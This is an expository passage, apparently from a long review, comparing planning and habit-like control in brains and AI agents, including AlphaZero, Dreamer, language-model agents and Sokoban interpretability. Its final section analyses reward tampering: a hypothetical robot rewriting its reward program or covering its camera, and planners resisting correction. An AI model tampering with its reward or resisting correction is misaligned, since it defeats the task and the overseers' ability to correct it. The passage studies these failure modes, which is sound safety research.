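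An example with invented numbers shows why the theory predicts both results. Suppose planning earns 6 points per trial in the new task, stored values earn 5.5, and the effort of planning is as bad as losing 1 point. Planning's advantage is 0.5 points at normal stakes, which is too small to justify the effort, but 2.5 points at five times the stakes, which is enough. In the original task planning has no advantage, so raising the stakes doesn't make it worthwhile.

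Neither the 2005 theory nor Lee's can explain the effect of the stakes. In the 2005 theory, multiplying all rewards by five multiplies both systems' variances by 25, so the same system remains more certain. In Lee's theory, the balance doesn't change because higher stakes do not make either system's predictions more accurate. Keramati's rule seems to handle the new task better than Kool and colleagues say. If the stored estimates took account of the announced stakes, the value of information would rise fivefold while the average reward per second barely changed, so the rule would predict more planning. The rule has more difficulty with the original task, where the same reasoning wrongly predicts more planning.

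This makes the null result in the original task important, but that result is the weaker half of the evidence. Shahar and colleagues showed that planning scores from that task are noisy, so a small effect of stakes could have gone unnoticed.

Every theory of this kind also faces a regress. If the brain has to do a difficult calculation to decide whether to plan, it has already spent the effort it was trying to save. Keramati and colleagues answer that their rule needs only the stored estimates and a simple formula. Kool and colleagues propose that the choice of whether to plan is itself model-free, so the brain learns by trial and error which tasks tend to make planning worth the effort.

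Another possibility is that both processes start together and the habit is ready first. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised four responses, some for 4,000 trials over four days and others for about 40. The experimenters then swapped two of the responses. People with long practice gave the old responses more often when they had to react quickly, but not when they had more than 600 milliseconds. The plan therefore seems to override the habit if there is enough time to form it. But time is not the only factor. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people had to respond within 600 milliseconds, and the modelling suggests that at least half of them still adjusted a habit's influence according to whether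 it suited the current goal.

### AlphaZero and MuZero: a planner as teacher

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to play chess, shogi and Go at the highest level by playing against itself. Its neural network stores a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win. The program uses both in a search before every move:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves that the stored policy favours or that have turned out well earlier in the same search.
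2. When it reaches a position it has not examined yet, it takes the network's value for that position instead of playing the game to the end.
3. It passes this value back along the line of moves that led there, and starts again from the current position. In training it does this 800 times per move.
4. It chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.
5. Training then shifts the stored policy towards the search's choices, and the stored value towards the actual result of the game.

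Suppose the stored policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search finds a problem with the first move and tries the three moves 200, 560 and 40 times, so the policy's new target is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. In the next similar position, the search will begin with the second move and can spend its time looking further ahead. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) describes this as learning by imitation, with a planner as the teacher that improves along with the policy.

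AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as its world model, while its successor, MuZero, has to learn a model from experience. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, classes MuZero with planners that search through *latent* states, which are compressed internal descriptions of a situation. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and likely moves, but does not have to predict what the board or screen will look like. This saves effort, since most details of a screen don't matter for the choice. But if food and water had always been worth the same during training, such a model would not need to store which path led to which. It might then fail a devaluation test even though it searches ahead.

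AlphaZero and MuZero resemble one proposal about brains quite closely. Daw and colleagues suggested in 2005 that an animal could search part of the way and use stored values for the rest, comparing uncertainties at each stage to decide whether to go on. AlphaZero also combines partial search with stored values, but in training it makes the same number of search passes for an obvious move as for a difficult one, so it doesn't arbitrate between the two methods in the sense of the theories above. It also learned its stored policy by playing millions of games, which no animal could do.

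### Dreamer: practising inside a learned model

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, use their world model to train a policy rather than to plan each action. Like Dyna, they learn from simulated experience, but they simulate whole sequences of latent states with neural networks. The agent first learns from recorded experience how its actions change its latent state. It then imagines many short sequences and adjusts its policy to get more reward in them. In the real environment, it follows that policy.

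In early versions, this adjustment also used the fact that the model is differentiable. The program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted reward, and adjust the policy to increase that reward, instead of trying many actions and comparing them. Zhu describes the general result as building the optimisation into the policy's parameters, so the agent doesn't have to solve a planning problem at every step.

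The third version of Dreamer, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Dreamer 4, from later in 2025, also collected diamonds, but it learned only from recorded play and then practised only in its model.

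The biological parallel is replay. Kool and colleagues note that place cells in the hippocampus repeat sequences of activity during rest and sleep, and that motor skills can improve after a rest without more practice. If these sequences train stored values, the brain learns in something like the way Dreamer does. But people and rats also seem to plan when they choose, and Dreamer does not. Like a Dyna agent, Dreamer would keep going to devalued food until it had practised with the new reward.

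A policy trained inside a model also learns from the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the policy will learn to go there. Zhu notes that errors in places the agent visits can therefore matter more than larger errors elsewhere, so average prediction accuracy is a poor measure of a model's usefulness. One remedy is *model predictive control*, in which an agent plans several steps, takes only the first, looks at what happened and plans again. This lets the agent correct errors as they occur, but it has to search at every step.

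### How much does planning add?

Researchers can measure how much planning contributes to a system by removing it and seeing how much worse the system does, which is called an ablation study. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone, playing whichever move its policy favoured, had a rating of 3,055. That gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of more than 200,000 to one. Yet the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015, so training had put a lot of the knowledge gained from search into the stored policy.

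Go is unusually well suited to search, because the rules are exact and one overlooked reply can lose a game. Jessica Hamrick and colleagues removed parts of MuZero's planning across a wider range of tasks in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021). Planning helped most during learning, by giving the policy better targets and the agent better experience to learn from. Shallow searches did as well as more complex ones except in the tasks that required the most reasoning. Planning alone did not make the agents cope well with unfamiliar situations.

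Zhu describes a similar result in robotics. Fast-WAM, a 2026 system, learns to predict video and choose actions together. It can act without predicting any future images, and it performs about as well as systems that predict them before acting. Learning to predict seems to have given the network representations that are useful whether or not it uses the predictions when it acts.

Planning can also replace training. Geffner reports that a planner with no training played Atari video games about as well as DQN, a model-free learner that needed a great deal of training. The planner took about half a second per move, whereas DQN responded almost at once. However, the planner could try out moves in the game's own software, an advantage few agents have outside games.

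### Language-model agents

Most current agents that write software, search the web or use a computer are built on large language models. Such a model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program. A test or another model scores the result, and training makes the words and actions of successful attempts more likely. This training method is usually model-free, because it doesn't use predictions of the next state to determine which actions to strengthen.

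The agent that results is harder to classify. Text contains countless descriptions of what happens when someone does something, so a model that predicts text well has learned a lot about consequences. Zhu makes the connection precise by treating an agent's history as one long text in which actions and observations alternate. Let h be the history so far, g the task, a the next action and o′ the observation that follows. Then

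p(a, o′ | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g)

The first factor on the right is a policy, because it gives the probability of each action. The second is a world model, because it gives the probability of each result. A network that learns to predict the whole text learns both, without a separate part for either. But Zhu warns that predicting plausible text does not guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar actions or long sequences of them.

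Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. An agent that has to book a trip might list the constraints, compare two routes and notice that one connection is too short before it opens a booking page. Some of this resembles forward search, since the agent describes where an action would lead and rejects it for that reason. But the same text can contain arithmetic, remembered facts or a plan copied from a familiar example, and the design does not require the agent to predict the result of each option before it chooses.

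Zhu describes web agents, including WebDreamer and WebWorld, that use a separate world model to predict what a website will do, so they can compare the predicted results of several clicks before choosing one. This is especially useful on the web because some actions, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, are hard to undo. Other researchers train the agent itself to predict the results of its actions, then let it act without a separate simulator. Like Dreamer, such an agent does the extra work in training and can act quickly afterwards.

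Researchers have also begun to use general-purpose language models to control robots directly. Zhu cites two 2026 studies of GPT-6 Astra and sees this approach as a promising way to add long-term reasoning to robots, whose predictive models mostly predict only a short way ahead. However, a robot that is about to drop a cup must react before a language model could finish a long chain of reasoning, so here too the designer needs a rule for when the robot should reason before acting.

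### Deciding how long to think

The simplest arbitrator for a language model is the user. Developers let people choose a low or high level of thinking effort, which changes how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. A program can also make the choice. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a *router* to send each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned first. The router chose based on how complex the request was, whether it needed tools and whether the user had asked for careful thought. OpenAI trained it partly on cases where users had switched models themselves.

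A model can learn to make this decision without a router. *AdaptThink* (2025) presents a training method that gives a small bonus for answering without written reasoning. If a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is 0.05, the model maximizes its expected reward by reasoning only when that raises its chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points. On three sets of mathematics problems, the method cut the average length of a small model's answers by 53% and raised its accuracy by 2.4%.

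This is very close to what Kool and colleagues propose for the brain. The bonus has the same effect as a penalty on effort, and the model avoids the regress because it learns by trial and error when reasoning is worth the effort. Like any learned rule of this kind, the model's rule can fail on problems unlike those in training. For example, the model may answer without reasoning when a question looks easy but contains a trap. Keramati's rule partly addresses this problem, because unfamiliar situations widen the range of possible values and so raise the value of planning. However, an agent could use that rule only if it had a good measure of its own uncertainty.

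### System 1 and System 2

Developers and journalists often call quick answers "System 1" and written reasoning "System 2", after Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. Geffner draws a more careful comparison between learners, such as DQN, and solvers, which work from an explicit model of the problem. Learners need long training and then respond quickly, but only to problems like those they have met. Solvers need no training and can handle any problem described in the right form, but they have to work through each one. A good system needs both because most planning problems are too large to search completely, so, as Geffner argues, a System 2 could not work without a System 1 to guide it. In AlphaZero, the stored policy guides the search.

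The labels are more misleading for language models. The same network usually produces both quick and long answers, and it generates each word of its reasoning in the same way as each word of a direct answer. When it reasons at length, it can use what it has already written as a kind of working memory. The length of a response also does not show whether it is model-based, because a long text may never predict the result of an action and a quick reply may draw on a great deal of knowledge about consequences.

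Kahneman's terms also involve ideas that have no clear counterpart in a program, such as conscious and unconscious thought. They can suggest that slow answers are rational and fast ones biased. Daw and colleagues rejected a similar picture of the brain, in which impulses interfere with a rational planner. In their theory, both systems pursue the same rewards, and stored values are sometimes more accurate than planning.

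### LeCun's architecture and other designs based on people

The computer scientist Yann LeCun set out a complete design for an agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and compared its two ways of acting with Kahneman's systems. In "Mode-1" the agent perceives a situation and a stored policy produces an action directly. In "Mode-2" it goes through several steps:

1. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions.
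2. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
3. A cost module scores those states. Part of it is fixed by the designer, much like an innate reward function, and part of it learns to predict future costs.
4. The actor changes the sequence to lower the predicted cost, and repeats this until it finds a good plan.
5. The agent carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again.

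The agent can then train its Mode-1 policy to imitate the results of Mode-2, so a skill that needs planning at first becomes automatic. Another module, the configurator, sets up the others for the current task. LeCun suggests that the agent has a single world model, which the configurator adjusts for each task, and that a similar arrangement could explain why people can concentrate on only one difficult problem at a time.

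LeCun's design copies more from psychology than AlphaZero or Dreamer does, but its account of arbitration is the least developed of the three. LeCun assigns arbitration to the configurator and leaves open how it would learn to do this.

Most work on the proposal has gone into the world model. LeCun favours a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a compressed description of the next observation instead of every pixel. Zhu describes an extreme failure in which the network gives every situation the same description, so it predicts the next description perfectly but has learned nothing. LeWorldModel, a 2026 design, prevents this by forcing the descriptions to spread out in a fixed statistical pattern. It learns what follows from each action, and an agent can use it for model predictive control.

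In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) model arbitration more directly on the brain. Their design combines stored action values with a world model and weights the two by their recent reward and state prediction errors, as in Lee's theory. It adds a Pavlovian system, in which cues attract or repel the agent regardless of the rewards its actions have brought. They tested the design on four simulated drones that had to locate a radio transmitter on a grid of 24 by 36 squares. The attractive cues were gates that gave a clear line to the transmitter, and the repellent cues were areas without satellite positioning.

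In 60 runs, drones with Pavlovian cues learned much faster than drones without them. Adding the world model brought a further improvement, and drones with all the components did best. These comparisons resemble an ablation study, but they reveal little about arbitration because Guidi and colleagues did not compare their changing weight with a fixed one. The cues also came with their own bonuses and penalties, so some of the advantage may reflect extra information about the map. The model-based part was a version of Dyna with four simulated updates for each real step. Like Dreamer, these drones used their model to learn from simulated experience, and the experiment did not test whether planning at the moment of choice would have helped them.

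## Can an agent trained without a model learn to plan anyway?

"Model-free" can describe how an agent learns or how it chooses once it has learned. The simple agent at the junction is model-free in both senses, because it learns only a table of values and can only choose by comparing the entries. A large neural network may be model-free only in how it learns. Model-free training strengthens whatever leads to more reward, but it doesn't determine what the network calculates between seeing a situation and choosing an action. If predicting the results of actions earns more reward, training may produce a network that predicts them, even though nobody gave it a world model or trained it to build one.

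*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent cannot be good at a wide range of goals without learning accurate information about what its actions do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can observe the world directly.

### A theorem about general agents

The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and never chooses at random. It receives a goal, which is a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charging station. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching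 an engineer.

For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent learned or how it works inside.

Under these conditions, an outsider who knows only which action the agent picks for each goal can estimate every transition probability P. The error is at most

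√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability P = 0.5. For an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimate of P is at most √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.11. At a depth of n = 501, the limit drops to about 0.03. P can also be estimated to within about 0.03 from an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, if it maintains that ratio to a depth of 5,001.

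The guarantee is weak for rare transitions. If P = 0.01, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.02 for the agent with n = 51, which is twice the probability. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may never need to learn these transitions.

### Reading a probability from choices

The proof gives the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it picks. Suppose the left path at the junction leads to food four times in five and to water otherwise, and the agent can always walk back. An outsider who doesn't know this could find it out as follows:

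1. Tell the agent to go left from the junction ten times, and either to reach the food at most k times or to reach it more than k times. The agent must announce its choice between these alternatives with its first move.
2. Record the first move.
3. Repeat this with larger and larger values of k until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k".
4. Divide that value of k by ten.

With k = 7, the chance of reaching the food more than seven times is 68%, so a good agent picks "more than". With k = 8, the chance of reaching it at most eight times is 62%, so the agent switches, and the estimate is 8/10 = 0.8. A less reliable agent might switch later. If δ = 0.5, it can still pick "more than eight", because the 38% chance of success is over half of 62%. But it cannot pick "more than nine", which has only an 11% chance, so the estimate is either 0.8 or 0.9.

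The agent never has to carry out any of these goals, because the outsider only needs to see its first move. The procedure is like working out how likely someone thinks rain is from the bets they accept.

### Why the range of goals matters

Richens and colleagues also prove that, by contrast, if an agent's goals all concern the very next step, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. An agent that goes left to get food has to know only that no other action is more likely to lead to food. Going left could be the best choice whether both paths nearly always led to food or almost never did.

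The theorem also doesn't cover an ordinary Q-learner, because its values take later rewards into account but only for one reward function. Countless arrangements of paths and rewards could have produced the stored values of 10 and 4 at the junction. An agent has to learn how its world works when it must handle many goals that each take several steps.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that designers might as well build the model explicitly. The first conclusion is correct if "model-free" means lacking the information in a model. But the theorem allows model-free training to produce a general agent, as long as the agent learns that information during training. Whether designers should build the model explicitly depends on which method learns it more easily, which the theorem doesn't cover.

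Their experiments also leave open whether an agent without a built-in model acquires one, because they used only model-based agents. They trained these agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices with a simpler version of the procedure. For the most experienced agents, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For the least experienced it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because these agents were themselves wrong about the world. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem does not allow. The experiments therefore confirm that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices alone.

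### Agents that act at random or cannot see where they are

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. These agents must have a δ below 0.5, because an agent with a δ of 0.5 could toss a coin between the alternatives and reveal nothing. The limit on the error is also looser, rising from 0.11 to 0.19 in the example with P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and δ = 0.1.

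Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The outsider can ask the agent to choose between several successes in a row and a single failure, instead of using goals that count successes in ten attempts. If the left path leads to food with probability 0.8, the probability of seven successes in a row is 0.21, of eight in a row 0.17, and of a single failure 0.2. A perfect agent therefore chooses seven successes over one failure, but one failure over eight successes. The outsider can calculate from these two choices alone that the probability lies between about 0.80 and 0.81.

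Surprisingly, the theorem also extends to worlds that the agent cannot fully observe, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually have gone left from the junction ten times without ever knowing it was at the junction. Its only real decision is the first move, and to choose it well, the agent must know how often the left path leads to food.

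This result depends on the agent's goals referring to the true state of the world. As Cifuentes points out, an agent with goals about what it observes may not need to know the hidden probabilities, and a penalty for taking too long might also overturn the result. Real agents usually have incomplete information and limited time, so it is uncertain how much of the extension applies to them.

### What it means to contain a model

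Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, but does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan. Similarly, a printed table of a town's sunrise times encodes the town's latitude, because an astronomer could calculate one from the other, but someone who looks up tomorrow's sunrise does not use the latitude.

In principle, a general agent could be just a huge list of the right move for every goal and situation. The theorem would apply to it, although it would never predict anything. Butlin would not count such a list as a model, because he requires a model to represent facts that could explain an agent's inputs or justify its actions. Zhu notes that the term "world model" is still loosely defined, and that some people apply it even to a policy that captures the world only implicitly.

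No real agent could store such a list, because the number of possible goals grows too quickly with depth. An agent has to work out what to do for goals it has never encountered, and a compact model of what leads to what would be very useful for that. So it is plausible that general agents use their models, but finding out whether they do requires examining their internal computations.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

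Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and onto marked targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a neural network called DRC to play it by model-free reinforcement learning. The network has a memory and runs through its layers several times before each move. It has no separate world model, but it rivalled agents that have one. It also solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

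Extra time might help for reasons other than planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence its actions. This definition does not require a separate model.

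Bush and colleagues began with *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square later in the game and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so they also trained probes on the board alone, and these did far worse.

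On a map of the board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network first forms an obvious route, then replaces it with a longer one when the first turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

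The network might still form these routes without using them. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short one. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never use, and the beginning of the long route as its next move. For comparison, they also made random changes of a similar size. The table shows how often the agent switched to the long route, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered:

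| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The plans also developed at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra time, as we would expect if it uses that time to plan.

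### How the network plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these channels carried over from one step to the next, the agent's puzzle-solving rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by only 10.5%.

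The network uses the connections between neighbouring squares to extend a route. If it plans to push a box right from one square, the connections raise the number for "right" on the next square, where the box would end up. The connections therefore encode what a push does, which is part of a world model. If the route runs into a wall, a negative number appears there and spreads back along the route, erasing it. When two good routes compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

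Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to improve the agent. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board after they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. They found the same main components in four other networks they had trained separately.

The network does not add up rewards along a route as a textbook planner would. The agent lost 0.1 reward for every step during training, but the numbers in the network's channels do not reflect a route's length. The agent tends to choose shorter routes because they usually join a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

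Sokoban probably encourages planning because almost every puzzle is new, so moves that solved earlier puzzles are of little use. But the network's knowledge of what a push does is built into connections that stay fixed after training. If boxes began to slide two squares at a time, it could not correct one entry in a model, as the model-based agent at the junction could. It would probably also fail a devaluation test, because the value of getting boxes onto targets is built in too. An agent can therefore look many moves ahead and still lack the flexibility that psychologists use to identify goal-directed action.

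Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network that played Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that played a small version of Pac-Man. They left open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. All these examples come from games on a grid, where the layout of the network can match the layout of the board.

### Recurrent networks on the two-step task

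Before the Sokoban studies, Jane Wang and colleagues reported in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) that model-free training can produce model-based behaviour. They trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, on many rounds of a two-step task in which planning helps. The model-free training slowly changed the network's connections. After training, the connections stayed fixed, but the network still adapted to new rewards through changes in its activity. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because one learning process produces another.

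The trained network showed the pattern that psychologists treat as the sign of planning. Jensen explains that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex works similarly. Slow model-free learning would shape its connections, and the activity in them would then do the fast learning. Jensen describes a later experiment on the orbitofrontal cortex that fits this account. Learning between sessions depended on changes in the connections between neurons, while learning within a session depended on the neurons' activity.

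Behaviour on this task is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiments. Wang's network may have worked like the learner that Akam and colleagues simulated, which only infers which pair is currently the good one and follows a fixed rule. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) argues that these networks' activity acts as a *belief state*, an estimate of the hidden facts about the agent's task, and that this helps to explain their model-based behaviour.

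Suppose one pair wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, and at first each is equally likely to be the good pair. The network chooses A, gets the pair that A rarely leads to, blue, and wins. The probability that blue is the good pair rises from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. The network then chooses B, because B earned more in training whenever blue was probably the good pair. It has used knowledge of the task's structure without searching ahead.

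Jensen describes a later version of Wang's model that comes closer to planning. This network can use a learned model of its environment to update its policy from imagined experience. Dyna does something similar, but it changes its stored values, whereas this network updates its policy through its activity alone.

### Language models on the two-step task

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave psychological experiments to GPT-3, an early large language model. They described each trial in words and added GPT-3's answers and the results to the text. GPT-3 showed signs of model-based learning on the two-step task but failed badly on a test of causal reasoning, so the two-step result does not establish that it had a good general understanding of what actions cause.

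*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychological tests for language models, uses the two-step task to measure "model-basedness". The test usually consists of 100 runs of 20 rounds each. Rare transitions occur on 30% of rounds, so each run has only about six of the trials that best distinguish model-based from model-free learners. Repeating the runs reduces noise, but it cannot rule out that a language model is following a learned rule rather than planning, a problem that also complicates results from rats and recurrent networks. The model's training data may even have included descriptions of the task.

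In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3 70B, as it performed a simplified version of the task. In each round, the model chose left or right twice and then received a reward. It played 30 rounds in each of 100 experiments, with random choices in the first seven rounds to help it explore. It earned significantly more than chance and often found the best policy, while a version with about a ninth as many parameters did no better than chance.

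A Q-learner predicted the model's choices better than a learner that considered only immediate rewards, and far better than one that repeated earlier choices. Demircan and colleagues then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activity into simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the reward prediction error. When they switched that feature off, the model performed worse and behaved less like a Q-learner.

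This is surprising for a model trained only to predict text, but it does not show that the model chose without planning. In this version of the task, each choice always led to the same place, so there were no rare transitions that could distinguish a planner from a Q-learner. Demircan and colleagues also did not include a planner among the learners they compared.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model does learn how states connect. They showed it a random walk through 15 named points in three clusters, with no rewards. After about 100 steps it predicted possible next points almost perfectly, and its activity came to resemble a successor representation. This is a little like the latent learning of Blodgett's rats, although the model did not have to use what it had learned to navigate.

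More recent studies of the task have mostly used language models to predict people's choices. Centaur, from 2025, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 experiments. Its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of human thinking. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models could predict people's two-step choices about as well without such training if they had information about the task's structure. They warn against inferring that a system thinks as people do because its answers match theirs. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the choices of 306 people to test models of human behaviour on the task, including one in which the balance between planning and stored values shifts with fatigue. Predicting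 the choices of a person who plans is different from planning, so neither study can establish how a language model makes its own choices.

A single score for planning may be too crude. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) finds that language models' performance on planning problems reflects two distinct abilities: knowing what an action does and when it is possible, and knowing which states a series of actions can reach. It also finds that model size and written reasoning do not affect both equally. A model could therefore predict each step correctly and still misjudge where a long plan leads.

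GPT-3 and Llama 3 are far behind today's models, so their results are a poor guide to how well current agents plan. The Sokoban experiments suggest a better test than another round of two-step choices. Researchers could look for where a language model represents the expected result of an action, change that representation, and see whether the model then chooses differently.

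## Does each kind of agent pursue its reward?

Model-free training can produce an agent that plans, but the agent's goal may not be reward, even though training increases the reward it gets. Reward can drive learning without becoming something the agent aims for. In Thorndike's account, satisfaction strengthened the cat's tendency to pull the loop, whether or not the cat had any idea of satisfaction.

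### One cleaning robot, several designs

Suppose a robot has to tidy a room with ten pieces of rubbish on the floor. A program counts the pieces in a photograph from a ceiling camera and sets the robot's reward to 10 minus that count, minus another 2 if the robot used power for cleaning. The robot therefore earns 8 for tidying the whole room and 0 for leaving it untouched.

Instead of doing the task, the robot could also interfere with the process that produces its reward, which is called *reward tampering*. It could rewrite the program to always give 100. Or it could cover the camera, so that the picture shows no rubbish and the program gives 10.

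Whether a model-free robot tampers depends on what it has happened to try. If it has only ever cleaned, it has a stored value of about 8 for cleaning and, we assume, 0 for anything it has never tried. It therefore cleans, although tampering would earn more. If it rewrites the program once by accident, a learning rate of 0.2 raises the stored value of rewriting from 0 to 20, and the robot then prefers to rewrite. It would have to cover the camera by accident eight times before the stored value of doing so exceeded that of cleaning.

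A planner can foresee the effects of tampering without trying it. What it does depends on what it evaluates:

| What the planner evaluates | Clean | Rewrite program | Cover camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | 8 | 100 | 10 |
| The predicted picture, by today's program | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| The predicted room, by today's program | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that chooses actions by predicting its own reward rewrites the program that computes the reward. One that scores predicted camera pictures covers the camera, and only the one that scores the predicted state of the room cleans. All three could have the same world model. A planner can also evaluate outcomes by learned values, and then its choice depends on what those values became attached to in training. It cleans if they became attached to rubbish in the bin, and covers the camera if they became attached to a picture with no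 rubbish in it.

### Reward as a training signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents do not generally pursue reward. A note from 2023 limits the essay to model-free methods that train a policy directly. In these methods, reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. For example, if someone rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins at that moment, so the reward strengthens its routines for spotting and grabbing rubbish.

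The robot might later learn that pressing the button would change its network so that it pressed the button more often. Even then, nothing in its present network makes it seek that change. If it steers towards tidy rooms, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because it will stop tidying if it comes to care about buttons.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it need not favour agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects too. Evolution likewise selected people for reproduction without making reproduction their only aim. These are good arguments against assuming that trained agents seek reward by definition, but they don't show that reward-seeking is unlikely.

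Turner allows for exceptions. If someone buys a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought. A robot that presses the button while exploring will also tend to press it again, so Turner advises keeping the button away until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it. Theorems guarantee that some learners eventually find the policy with the most reward, but only if they try everything often enough. Turner considers this irrelevant to real agents, since many of the things they could try would destroy them.

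*When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) addresses an objection by the writer Gwern, who argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. Planners are the clearest case. Turner accepts that an agent pursues reward if its choices come mainly from an explicit search for reward, as with AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise predicted reward. Turner does not say the same of AlphaZero, whose search depends heavily on learned values. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of agent people will build.

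### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out which designs give a planner a reason to tamper. To stop it from rewriting its reward function, they discuss an idea of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, which is to have the planner judge every predicted future by the reward function it has now. At step k, the planner maximises

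Σ R(sₜ; θₖ) instead of Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

where sₜ is the predicted state at a later step t, θₜ is the reward function in force at that step, and θₖ is the one in force now. Rewriting the program changes only the later reward functions, which no longer appear in the sum. This is why rewriting scores 0 in the last two rows of the table.

Such a planner may still resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks by mistake. It changes to the correct one if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. The best policy depends on the design:

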